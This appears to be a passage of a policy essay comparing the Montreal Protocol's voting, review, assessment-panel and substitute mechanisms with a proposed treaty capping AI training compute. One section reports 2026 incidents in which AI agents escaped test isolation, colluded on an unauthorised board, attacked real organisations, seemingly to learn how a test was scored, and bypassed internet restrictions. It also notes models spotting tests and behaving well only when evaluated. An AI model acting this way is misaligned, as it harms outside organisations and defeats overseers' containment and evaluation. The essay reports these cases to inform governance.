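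States could also leave. A party could give notice of withdrawal after being bound for four years, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. A country bound from January 1989 could therefore have left in January 1994 at the earliest, a year before the first London cut but not before the first Copenhagen cut. No state has withdrawn. Leaving would have exposed a country to the treaty's trade bans, and after 1990 a state that refused an amendment lost the right to trade in the substances that amendment covered.

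### Four-year reviews and four-month doublings

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length was doubling about every four months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. METR found a slower doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

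The growth over any interval is:

growth = 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

The London meeting took place 33 months after the signing in Montreal. With a four-month doubling time, 33 months is 8.25 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 304, and four years is 12 doublings, or a factor of 4,096. The last column below instead shows how much effective compute would grow under a fixed cap if methods improved threefold a year.

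| Interval in the ozone treaty | Months | Task length, doubling every 4 months | Task length, doubling every 7 months | Effective compute under a fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment, from proposal to entry into force (default minimum) | 12 | 8× | 3.3× | 3× |
| London Amendment, from agreement to entry into force | 25 | 76× | 12× | 10× |
| Montreal signing to London meeting | 33 | 304× | 26× | 21× |
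| Longest gap between reviews | 48 | 4,096× | 116× | 81× |

If models could handle one-hour tasks when governments signed a treaty, then at the fastest rate they could handle tasks of nearly eight working weeks by the time of its equivalent of the London meeting, and about two working years by the end of a four-year review cycle. This probably overstates growth under a cap, because part of the trend comes from growth in training compute, which the cap would limit. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The last column is a better estimate of growth under a cap, but even its 81-fold rise between reviews would defeat the cap's purpose.

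The four-year cycle was only a minimum. The parties met every year from 1989 to 1992, and a third of them could call an extraordinary meeting. The main delay was the year that an adjustment needed for notice and entry into force. AI negotiators could shorten both periods to weeks, since changing a FLOP threshold does not require anyone to rebuild a factory. Choosing the new threshold would be harder to speed up, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely.

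Governments could avoid much of that delay by copying the Protocol's clause on the 50% cut. A treaty could lower its ceiling by two-thirds every year unless a large majority voted to stop the cut. Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling would fall to about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, which would cancel the 81-fold gain in the table. Governments would still need reviews to correct the rate, but a late or deadlocked review would no longer loosen the limit.

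### The European Union's adjustable threshold

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change the Act's training-compute threshold without new legislation. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a legal instrument for changing certain details of a law. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and crossing it brings extra duties. A general-purpose model above it counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its developer can show otherwise.

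A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. They can extend the period by three more. So the Commission's proposal passes by default, much as the half cut did in 1987, and the process can be faster than an ozone adjustment.

The European rule is a poor example of a ratchet, however, because the Commission could raise or lower the threshold and still follow the Act. The Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the number. But if leading developers all train far above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission could also raise it so that the duties apply only to the most advanced models.

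### Starting strict and relaxing later

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July workshop paper, Finke (2026) expects an AI agreement to move in the opposite direction from the ozone treaty. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China agree on a ceiling for training compute, and asks when they should raise it. Finke argues that AI moves too quickly for the parties to begin, as the ozone negotiators did, with a convention that sets no limits. In Finke's view, they should apply limits from the first day and decide later how to relax them.

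A condition for raising the cap should, in Finke's account, do four things:

- measure whether the risk has really fallen
- be easy to verify
- leave governments enough control over their own policy
- resemble something that has worked in earlier treaties

A condition for lifting the cap that is easy to verify may be a poor measure of safety or open to manipulation. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it gives little indication of whether AI has become safe, and developers could spend the final year preparing for a rush. Progress in safety research would be a much more accurate test, but experts would argue about whether it had been met. A period without AI accidents is easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose.

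Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A country could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this notice period on how fast a rival outside the agreement could catch up, since the quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The ozone treaty was far harder to leave, because a country had to wait four years and then give a year's notice. Four months would be shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. Finke would drop the exit clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of building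 frontier AI.

This plan is weak when the parties disagree. Under the 1987 treaty, disagreement left the half cut in place. Finke's plan requires agreement for an extension, so a government that wanted to resume large training runs could refuse every proposed condition and wait for the five years to run out. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen subset of countries might be enough, which would help if the subset excluded the government holding out.

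A better default would be to leave the cap in place until the parties agreed to raise it. This might deter some signatories, since a country that changed its mind about AI could be bound indefinitely. Even with this default, the parties would have to cut the cap regularly just to keep it as strict as it was at the start.

### Whether the United States and China would accept majority votes

The United States and China both belong to the ozone treaty, so both have accepted that other governments could, in principle, outvote them on their use of chemicals. China joined in 1991, after the London meeting had drawn up the new voting rule. The US Congress went further in 1990, when it told the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the national phaseout if the protocol adopted a faster schedule, so American law tightened along with the treaty without a new vote in Congress.

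In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a case about exemptions for methyl bromide, a U.S. federal appeals court ruled that decisions the parties had made after ratification were not law it could enforce. The judges saw serious constitutional problems in letting an international body make American law. The case did not concern adjustments to the Protocol's limits, but opponents of a compute treaty would cite it.

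The stakes would also be much higher, because governments treat advanced AI as a source of military and economic power, which CFCs never were. Finke expects signatories to value their freedom of action, partly because their views of AI's risks and benefits may change faster than their views in other areas of policy. In a pessimistic but plausible scenario, where no country can shut down another's data centres, the main penalty for a violation would be a damaged reputation. Washington and Beijing each seem unlikely to stop a training run they consider vital just because a conference outvoted them.

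Either ozone voting rule, if applied to frontier AI, could let a single country block tighter limits. If the 1987 rule counted compute instead of CFC consumption, a country with more than half of the members' compute could block any tightening alone, and the United States probably has that much. The London rule requires a majority in each of two groups. If the groups were countries with and without frontier developers, the first might consist of only the United States and China, and each would have a veto because a majority of two is two.

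The AI treaty drafts differ on the same question. Scher and colleagues give each of the two countries a veto over lasting urgent changes, while the companion text relies on a council majority. A treaty with the two-country veto looks much more likely to be signed. But if its cap were fixed, either government could block every cut while better methods weakened the limit. If the treaty scheduled the cuts in advance, the same veto would protect them, because each government would need the other's consent to stop one.

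## The scientific assessment panels

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its ozone limits by a two-thirds vote, and Article 6 requires them to review every four years whether there is reason to do so. At least a year before each review, they must convene panels of scientific, environmental, technical and economic experts, who have a year to report back through the secretariat. The experts report on the state of the ozone layer and on what industry could do about it, but only the parties vote on the limits.

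### Who sat on the panels

Four panels, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics, started work in October 1988, three months before the treaty entered into force. According to *Assessment Panels*, an archived overview of their work, the parties merged the technology and economics panels shortly after the London meeting in 1990, leaving the three that exist today.

The original terms of reference, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VI*, called for internationally recognised experts from as many parts of the world as possible. A committee of chairmen picked the members of the science panel. They wrote long chapters on polar ozone, global trends and model predictions, plus a ten-page summary for policymakers. The environment panel covered human health, plants, marine life, air quality and damage to materials. The technology panel reviewed each industry that used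 the chemicals.

The panels had to report ten months before the London meeting. A working group of the parties then had to combine the panels' findings into one document, which the secretariat would send out eight months before the meeting. Proposals to change the limits were due six months before it, so governments had about two months to turn the combined findings into proposals.

Hundreds of scientists now contribute to the science panel's assessments. The technology panel has about 18 to 22 members, roughly half of them from developing countries, and five committees of about 20 people each. Governments nominate its members, but the rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer* exclude serving government representatives and bar members from taking instructions from governments or companies. Members work by consensus, record minority views and meet without observers. The panel may not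 recommend policy or judge national plans.

The panels have often reported more frequently than Article 6 requires. In July 1989, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) argued that the article's phrase "at least every four years" allowed a review every two years if the science kept moving quickly. The next major assessment came out in 1991, in time for the Copenhagen meeting, and others followed in 1994, 1998 and 2002. The technology panel also reports on alternatives every year.

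### From the ozone hole to the 1989 assessment

In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 7 percent of global ozone. Its estimate rose to about 16 percent in 1979 and fell to 2 to 4 percent in 1984. A government that wanted to wait could reasonably cite the 1984 estimate.

In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that by 1984 the October ozone layer above their station at Halley Bay was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but the processing software had flagged them as probable errors because they fell outside the expected range.

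Scientists thought the hole might come from chlorine destroying the ozone, winds lifting ozone-poor air from below, or the solar cycle. To find out, NASA and its partners flew two research aircraft from Punta Arenas in southern Chile in August and September 1987. One, a civilian version of the U-2 spy plane called the ER-2, could sample the air inside the hole.

If chlorine was the cause, the ER-2 should have found high levels of chlorine monoxide (ClO), which forms as chlorine destroys ozone. In late August, it found plenty of ClO over Antarctica while ozone was still close to normal. By 16 September, ozone had collapsed in the same region, and along the flight path it fell closely in step with rises in ClO. The order of events was strong evidence that chlorine was the cause. Delegates signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September, and NASA announced the first results about two weeks later.

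In March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists that NASA had organised with other agencies, reported that ozone had declined over the populated northern latitudes as well as over Antarctica. The panel had rechecked two decades of records from ground stations and satellites, corrected them for instrument errors, and found that natural processes could not explain the northern decline. UNEP's *Note by the Executive Director* (1989) gives the confirmed winter loss as 2 to 6 percent between 1969 and 1986. It also cites an estimate that each 1 percent of ozone lost could raise the rate of non-melanoma skin cancer by 3 percent.

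### Why a half cut was not enough

A simple calculation shows why the 1987 limits could not stabilise the amount of CFCs in the air. Each year the stock grows by whatever industry emits and shrinks by whatever the atmosphere destroys:

yearly change = emissions − (stock ÷ lifetime)

For the stock to hold steady, emissions have to fall to the level of the yearly loss. The table uses rounded values for the late 1980s and the lifetimes of 52 and 102 years given earlier for the two main CFCs.

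| | CFC-11 | CFC-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock in the air (million tonnes) | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Destroyed each year (thousand tonnes) | 108 | 87 |
| Emitted each year (thousand tonnes) | 350 | 450 |
| Cut needed to hold the stock steady | 69% | 81% |
| Eventual stock if emissions only halve | 1.6 times as large | 2.6 times as large |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's first report (1990) gave a similar estimate, an immediate cut of 70 to 75 percent for CFC-11 and 75 to 85 percent for CFC-12. Some scientists in the 1980s thought CFC-12 lasted longer than 102 years in the atmosphere, and a lifetime of 140 years raises the required cut to about 86 percent. By any of these estimates, halving was far too little, even if every country took part. Even a cut of 85 percent would only have kept chlorine at a level that was already producing an ozone hole each spring.

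In 1987, governments could disagree about whether a 50 percent cut was prudent or excessive, but by 1989 anyone who accepted the measured emissions and atmospheric lifetimes also had to accept that such a cut would fail.

The four panels finished in mid-1989. UNEP's note, which drew on their work, warned that the Antarctic ozone hole might never recover under the existing limits and that each year of delay might add a decade to the recovery. It listed five options, from leaving the protocol alone to phasing out CFCs, halons and two solvents while restricting the replacements. The note's policy recommendation came from UNEP's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, not from the panels. He proposed cutting the listed chemicals by 95 percent by 2000 and eliminating them by 2005. In London, the parties chose an earlier end date for CFCs than he had proposed.

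### Recovery dates

Tolba warned in his note that the ozone hole might take centuries to repair fully, even under the strictest option. The forecasts have improved greatly since then, partly because later votes went further than any of the five options. The 2022 assessment, the tenth in the series, projected that Antarctic ozone would recover by about 2066. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) found in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* that the improvement so far has the pattern that falling chlorine should produce.

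Scientists have finished the Executive Summary of the 2026 assessment, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the US agency for ocean and atmospheric research. Other recent estimates put Antarctic recovery later than 2066, and The Pulse of NH reports that researchers now expect the hole to recover by the 2070s. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that emissions from feedstock chemicals and space debris could delay global recovery by up to a decade.

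The treaty leaves feedstock out of a country's total, even though some of it leaks. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 assessment found larger emissions than expected. A panel that measures the air can catch mistakes in the accounts, because leaked gas is in the atmosphere whether or not a ministry counted it. Such measurements also helped expose illegal production.

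These assessments are slow. For the 2026 edition, NOAA's timetable put drafts in late 2025, outside review in April and a panel meeting in July. Journals had to accept all the cited papers by 1 June, seven months before the final deadline. If the length of tasks that AI models can do doubled every four months, it would more than triple in those seven months. Heim and Koessler have suggested revising compute thresholds as often as every couple of months.

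### The scientific bodies for AI

AI has two rough counterparts to the ozone science panel. The older one is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UK government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The first edition came out in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries, and the second followed in February 2026. Bengio's team also released two shorter updates in late 2025, a much faster pace than the ozone panels usually keep. The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how well the safeguards work, and like the ozone panels, it leaves policy to governments.

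The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year the panel has to summarise the research on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI and present its findings to a UN meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

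Both bodies can give governments a shared account of the evidence, but neither can make a company hand over data or a model. A new report doesn't require any government to reconsider its limits, because there are no international limits. Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol linked assessments to the review of limits, so an assessment led to a meeting where parties could vote. A compute treaty could create the same link with one clause naming an existing panel and a review date.

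It is less clear whether AI needs one assessment or several. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews work by Pouget and Dennis, who favour several complementary reports because countries have different priorities and expertise. But several reports make it easier for each government to choose the one it likes. Ozone policy had this problem until the mid-1980s because national bodies produced separate assessments. Scientists then worked to combine them into a single international one. A treaty that sets one ceiling for everyone probably needs a single assessment, even if it draws on other reports.

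### What would play the part of chlorine

Chlorine was unusually convenient to measure. It directly caused the damage to the ozone layer, and scientists could express its level as a single number and forecast it decades ahead. Anyone with the right instruments could also check the number by sampling the air at a remote station, without permission from a CFC producer.

The best-known candidate for AI is METR's time horizon, which measures task length. METR collects tasks, measures or estimates how long skilled people need for each one, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a curve of success against task length and finds the task length at which the model succeeds 50 percent of the time. GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours in early 2026.

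The method becomes unreliable when a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, because the 50 percent point then lies beyond the longest tasks. For this reason, in the May 2026 update to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR could only put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what it can reliably measure with the current tasks. A correction in March had cut the values for other recent models by up to 20 percent.

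In both cases, the values being measured went beyond the range the measurers had planned for. NASA could reprocess its satellite data because the instrument had recorded the low ozone values. METR has to write new tasks, each of which might take a skilled person days or weeks, while the models keep improving. A treaty that relied on one test suite would need to pay for a replacement well before that suite stopped working.

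A time horizon also doesn't measure harm. A model that can do a week of programming may be dangerous or merely useful, depending on what else it can do and how it behaves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* summarises Luca Righetti's argument that tests for specific dangers have a different weakness. A model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti would prefer conclusive tests, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can do dangerous work with a model's help. Such trials take time, and developers may release a newer model before the results are available.

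Much of the best evidence is also inside the companies. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. This may be one of the most important numbers in the field. But Anthropic chose the definition, held the data and used its own models for the ratings, so outsiders can't check it the way they could check a CFC reading. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which would help if the evaluators can publish what they find.

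Experts disagree about the danger of frontier AI much more than ozone scientists disagreed about ozone depletion by 1989. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 2050 as its median date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a roughly 60 percent chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are about different events, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

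Ozone scientists disagreed until they found a mechanism for the damage and measured it by flying through the ozone hole. AI researchers also disagree, and they may converge in a similar way if they can show repeatedly that a particular property of models leads to a particular harm, which they have only begun to do.

### The ozone hole and the agent incidents of 2026

Some people hoped that a shocking event would prompt limits on AI, as the ozone hole had for CFCs. Several candidates appeared between July and September 2026. From 11 to 13 July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that take actions on computers on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking part in a test of hacking skills. METR investigated and reported on 26 August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that about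 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be working out how the test was scored.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause tool use by its most capable models during other training, testing and operation, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

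The events resemble those of 1985 in some ways. In July, an outside party, Hugging Face, disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The events also surprised people who knew the field well, and some of them publicly changed their position. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. But investigators worked much faster than in the ozone case. They published a detailed account of the July attack about six weeks after it ended, while scientists needed more than two years to tie the Antarctic hole to chlorine.

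The ozone hole came back every spring, and scientists could repeat the same measurement until nobody credible doubted it. Each AI agent incident had its own configuration mistakes, so a company can reasonably claim to have fixed the problem. The ozone evidence also pointed to one remedy, emitting less chlorine, while the incidents could support better containment, tighter permissions, outside inspectors or a ban on certain tests. The incidents support a limit on training compute only if larger models are more likely to behave this way or harder to contain when they do.

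A test by the UK's AI Security Institute resembles the aircraft measurements more than the incidents do. In simulations, an early version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs. The figure for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Testers can repeat the test on each new model and publish the trend, but two models are too few to establish one, and nobody has separated the effect of compute from the effects of training methods.

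Governments moved less than the executives did. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which sets no limit on training. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Similarly, the Antarctic ozone hole did not lead to a phaseout by itself.

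### Whether assessors should be able to order a pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would give experts much more power than the ozone panels have. Developers could train a model above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would test the model, check how well it is protected from theft, and examine the company's safety procedures and culture. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

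The argument for this is mainly about speed. An ozone adjustment takes a year, and in that time someone could train, steal or release a dangerous model. Institutes with access to a model would also be among the first outsiders to see a problem. If they first had to persuade a conference of governments, the developer's home country could delay the decision. Companies now decide when to pause and resume. Regulators in other industries already have this kind of power. A nuclear regulator, for example, can order a reactor to shut down without waiting for a treaty meeting.

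However, the tests may not be good enough to justify that power. The UK institute has cautioned that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Small changes to the wording of a prompt can change a model's score, and testers can't anticipate every dangerous use. Bengio and his colleagues also warned in their 2026 report that models have become better at telling a test from real use. An institute could stop a harmless project on weak evidence, or clear a dangerous one and give the public false confidence. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to show that a model is safe, but they accept that nobody can yet fully explain how these systems reach their conclusions.

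The power to pause could also damage the assessments. Governments could accept an ozone report they disliked because they could still bargain before the vote. If a finding by the technology panel had automatically closed a factory, companies and ministries would have had much more reason to fight over who sat on the panel and how it worded its findings. Safety institutes are already less independent than the ozone experts because they belong to governments that may want their own companies to win.

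This is harder because the most thorough evaluations require access to the model's internal workings and staff with security clearances, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from developers in its own country. The institutes would then have to trust each other's results, with American officials relying on Chinese officials' word that a Chinese model was safe, and vice versa. In early 2025, China had no official national institute, though five Chinese institutions together did similar work.

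A better arrangement would separate the finding from the decision. Governments could agree in advance on a measurable trigger and a fixed consequence, and the institutes would only report whether a model had met the trigger. Suppose the treaty required a 60-day pause for any model that attacked unauthorised targets in more than 10 percent of simulated runs. On the UK institute's figures, GPT-6 Astra would have triggered the pause but GPT-5.6 Sol would not. Governments could end the pause early only by a large majority, so a single country could not protect its own developer. The institutes would still have to update the tests often, because developers would train their models to pass them, and a model that recognised the simulation might behave well only during the tests.

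## Substitutes and the producers' interests

By 1989, scientists had shown that a 50 percent cut in CFCs was too small. The parties would still have found it hard to vote for a phaseout if nobody had known how to chill food or clean circuit boards without CFCs. But companies already had substitutes for some uses and were working on others, in large part because of the 50 percent cut.

### How the half cut paid for the substitutes

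DuPont, which sold CFCs under the name Freon and was the world's largest producer, started looking for alternatives in the 1970s. Its chemists found several, but *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's strategy, reports that all were too toxic or too expensive. In the early 1980s DuPont stopped funding the research. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, explained that the substitutes could never compete on price while CFCs were still on sale.

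A legal limit on CFCs meant that their price would rise as they became scarce, which made a more expensive substitute easier to sell. A company designing a new refrigerator could no longer count on a supply of CFCs, so it had reason to redesign early. Chemical companies could spend the hundreds of millions of dollars that each substitute required, because they knew customers would need it.

Much of that spending happens only once, which is why a second cut can be cheaper than the first:

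cost of a cut = development cost + (tonnes replaced × extra cost per tonne)

Suppose a country uses 100,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, a substitute costs $400 million to develop, and each tonne replaced costs an extra $2,000. Replacing the first 50,000 tonnes costs $500 million in the first year, including development. Replacing the other 50,000 adds only $100 million a year. In practice the last uses are usually the hardest to replace, so the extra cost per tonne rises, but the development cost is already paid.

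Some of the best substitutes came from outside the chemical industry. Refrigeration and air conditioning mostly moved to HCFCs and then HFCs, but makers of spray cans and some foams switched to other kinds of compounds. Electronics firms had cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, and DuPont expected to sell them a replacement, but many switched to water-based cleaning or to a process that needed no cleaning. One environmental manager told Maxwell and Briscoe that his firm had seen the ban coming and preferred to move at its own pace. The electronics firms' switch cost DuPont the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

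The forecasts had been gloomier. In 1975 a DuPont spokesman said that industries relying on CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. Shortly before the 1996 deadline, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed the phaseout, estimated in *The High Cost Of Cool* that it would cost $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for American cooling equipment alone.

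The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the Montreal terms would cost the country $21 billion through 2075. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, concludes that technological innovation made the actual cost lower than expected, though he gives no final figure. A total would be hard to calculate because many firms switched to substitutes while bringing out new products anyway.

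In EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), the cost up to 2000 depended heavily on how quickly users adopted CFC-saving methods. It was $2.9 billion if most industries were slow, and $1.1 billion if just five key groups moved quickly (hospitals, solvent users, aerosol makers, and the firms that build and service car air conditioners).

### DuPont's change of position

DuPont spent most of the 1970s defending CFCs. One of its executives told a Senate panel that the ozone theory was purely speculative. The company also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, a pledge that senators brought up in 1988.

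The fight over CFCs in spray cans hurt DuPont. American shoppers cut their purchases of aerosols by more than half, Johnson Wax gave up CFC propellants in 1975, and the government banned most remaining uses of them in 1978. European governments did not follow, so their producers kept selling CFCs for sprays while American factories had spare capacity. Maxwell and Briscoe say the aerosol ban cost American producers an estimated 20 percent of the world market. Inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade. By the mid-1980s, DuPont's Freon business was large but had thin profits.

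In 1986 two of the company's scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled the effects of continued CFC growth and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and the head of the industry's lobbying group expected strict American rules unless the industry acted first.

That September, DuPont came out in favour of a worldwide limit on emissions under the Vienna Convention. The company still saw no immediate hazard at current emission levels, but thought it prudent to limit emissions while scientists worked out how much growth was safe. It said alternatives could be on sale in volume in about five years if somebody provided the incentives.

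DuPont wanted a limit that applied to its competitors too. In 1987 it told Congress there was no crisis that called for the United States to regulate alone, according to *Du Pont*, a campaign group's critical case study. It preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years to the ten years the EPA had in mind. It accepted the treaty's 50 percent cut partly because the likely alternative was a faster phaseout at home, and partly because American negotiators assured it the treaty would give European producers no advantage.

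On 4 March 1988, Heckert wrote to senators who had reminded DuPont of its old pledge, refusing to stop production and saying the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, whose only member from industry was McFarland, published its findings. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would aim for a total phaseout. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988) reported that the company gave no date, and that its own analysis showed the rate of ozone destruction more than doubling over the next century under the Montreal terms. CFCs then brought DuPont about $600 million a year, roughly 2 percent of its total sales.

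DuPont attributed the decision entirely to science. One official told Congress that nobody had discussed its financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think nobody needed to, because managers had already decided in 1986 that the company's future lay with substitutes. A vice-president also argued that if DuPont didn't announce a withdrawal first, another producer would and would get the credit. Both accounts can be true, because the new findings explain why DuPont moved in March 1988 and not a year later, while the business case explains why it could decide in a few days.

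### Rules that suit the companies they bind

Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, argue that regulations work best when they bring tangible benefits to the companies they regulate. They distinguish two situations:

- In a "Stiglerian" situation, regulated companies lobby for the rules and profit from them, while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else. Rules like these tend to last. (The economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek out regulation.)
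- In an "Olsonian" situation, the benefits are spread thinly over the public while a few companies pay the costs, so those companies have good reason to fight. (Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups with a little.)

CFCs came to fit George Stigler's theory that regulation tends to benefit the industry it regulates. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. At five times the price, a company earns the same revenue from a fifth of the tonnage. The substitutes were also harder to make, which kept small producers out. Buyers had little reason to object, because the chemical was a small part of a product's cost. If a $600 refrigerator contained $2 worth of CFC, a tenfold price rise would add $18, or 3 percent.

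These profits depended on limits that bound every producer. If DuPont had given up CFCs alone, its customers could have bought them from Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain. ICI opposed strict limits in 1987, but by 1990 it too had seen the commercial opportunity in substitutes. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes DuPont's environmentalism as a way to encourage rules that raised its rivals' costs. Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances coalitions of "the green and the greedy", and recommend that regulators look for more of them.

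But producers' interests can also slow the move to substitutes. The EPA's economists noticed that if the government gave each producer a CFC quota, scarcity would raise prices and the producers would keep the extra money. They estimated these transfers at $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion by 2000. A producer might then gain from introducing substitutes late. If users were slow to adapt, a two-year delay would be worth more than $10 billion to the producers. The economists suggested a fee to remove this incentive, and Congress later taxed the windfall.

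DuPont's support for limits also did not extend to its own new products. In 1990 it was planning to meet up to 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs, and it told Congress that even the threat of limits on them would discourage investment. Congress limited them anyway. Limits came more slowly outside the United States, as the long HCFC timetable shows. An industry that profits from a ban on its old product may resist a ban on the replacement just as hard.

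### What the American government expected to gain

In the spring of 1987 the Reagan administration was divided over the treaty, with the EPA in favour of strong limits and the budget office sceptical of them. The president's Council of Economic Advisers helped to settle the argument. Thomas Moore, a member of the council, calculated in *Ozone Background Paper* (1987) that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer among people alive or born by 2075. He valued those lives at about $1.3 trillion and put the cost of the controls at no more than $13 billion, a ratio of roughly 100 to 1.

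Moore judged the further 30 percent cut justified, but with a much lower ratio of benefits to costs. It would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion. He noted that this step would come only after another review, when the cost of substitutes would be clearer. On his figures, the government could therefore safely agree to the half cut before knowing what its second part would cost.

The EPA's fuller 1988 analysis covered several options. The amounts below are in billions of 1985 dollars. They count U.S. benefits to people born before 2075 and U.S. costs through 2075.

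| Option | Benefits | Costs | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC freeze | 3,314 | 7 | $473 |
| 20% CFC cut | 3,396 | 12 | $283 |
| 50% CFC cut | 3,488 | 13 | $268 |
| 80% CFC cut | 3,553 | 22 | $162 |
| Montreal terms (50% CFC cut and halon freeze) | 3,575 | 21 | $170 |
| Montreal terms, United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | $65 |

Raising the cut from 20 to 50 percent added only about $1 billion in costs, because industry would already be adopting the new methods by then. Raising it from 50 to 80 percent added $9 billion in costs and $65 billion in benefits.

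The totals depend heavily on a few assumptions. The EPA valued each life at $3 million and discounted future benefits by only 2 percent a year. At 6 percent, the benefits from avoided cancer deaths were still about 12 times the costs of the Montreal terms. The EPA also left out the findings of the Ozone Trends Panel, which would have strengthened the case.

The last row shows that the United States would have gained $1,352 billion by following the Montreal terms even if no other country did. Most of this came from delaying the damage. Sunstein gives the projected ozone loss under each policy:

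| Year | No limits | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

By 2100, other countries' CFCs would have cancelled almost everything the United States had achieved alone. But in the meantime, millions of Americans would have spent their lives under a thicker ozone layer.

Sunstein concludes that ozone was not a standard prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. The United States had no reason to cheat, because cutting CFCs brought it a net benefit whether or not others joined in. It wanted a treaty because the benefits were more than twice as large if every country took part. Other countries' calculations were less favourable, and developing countries wanted payment.

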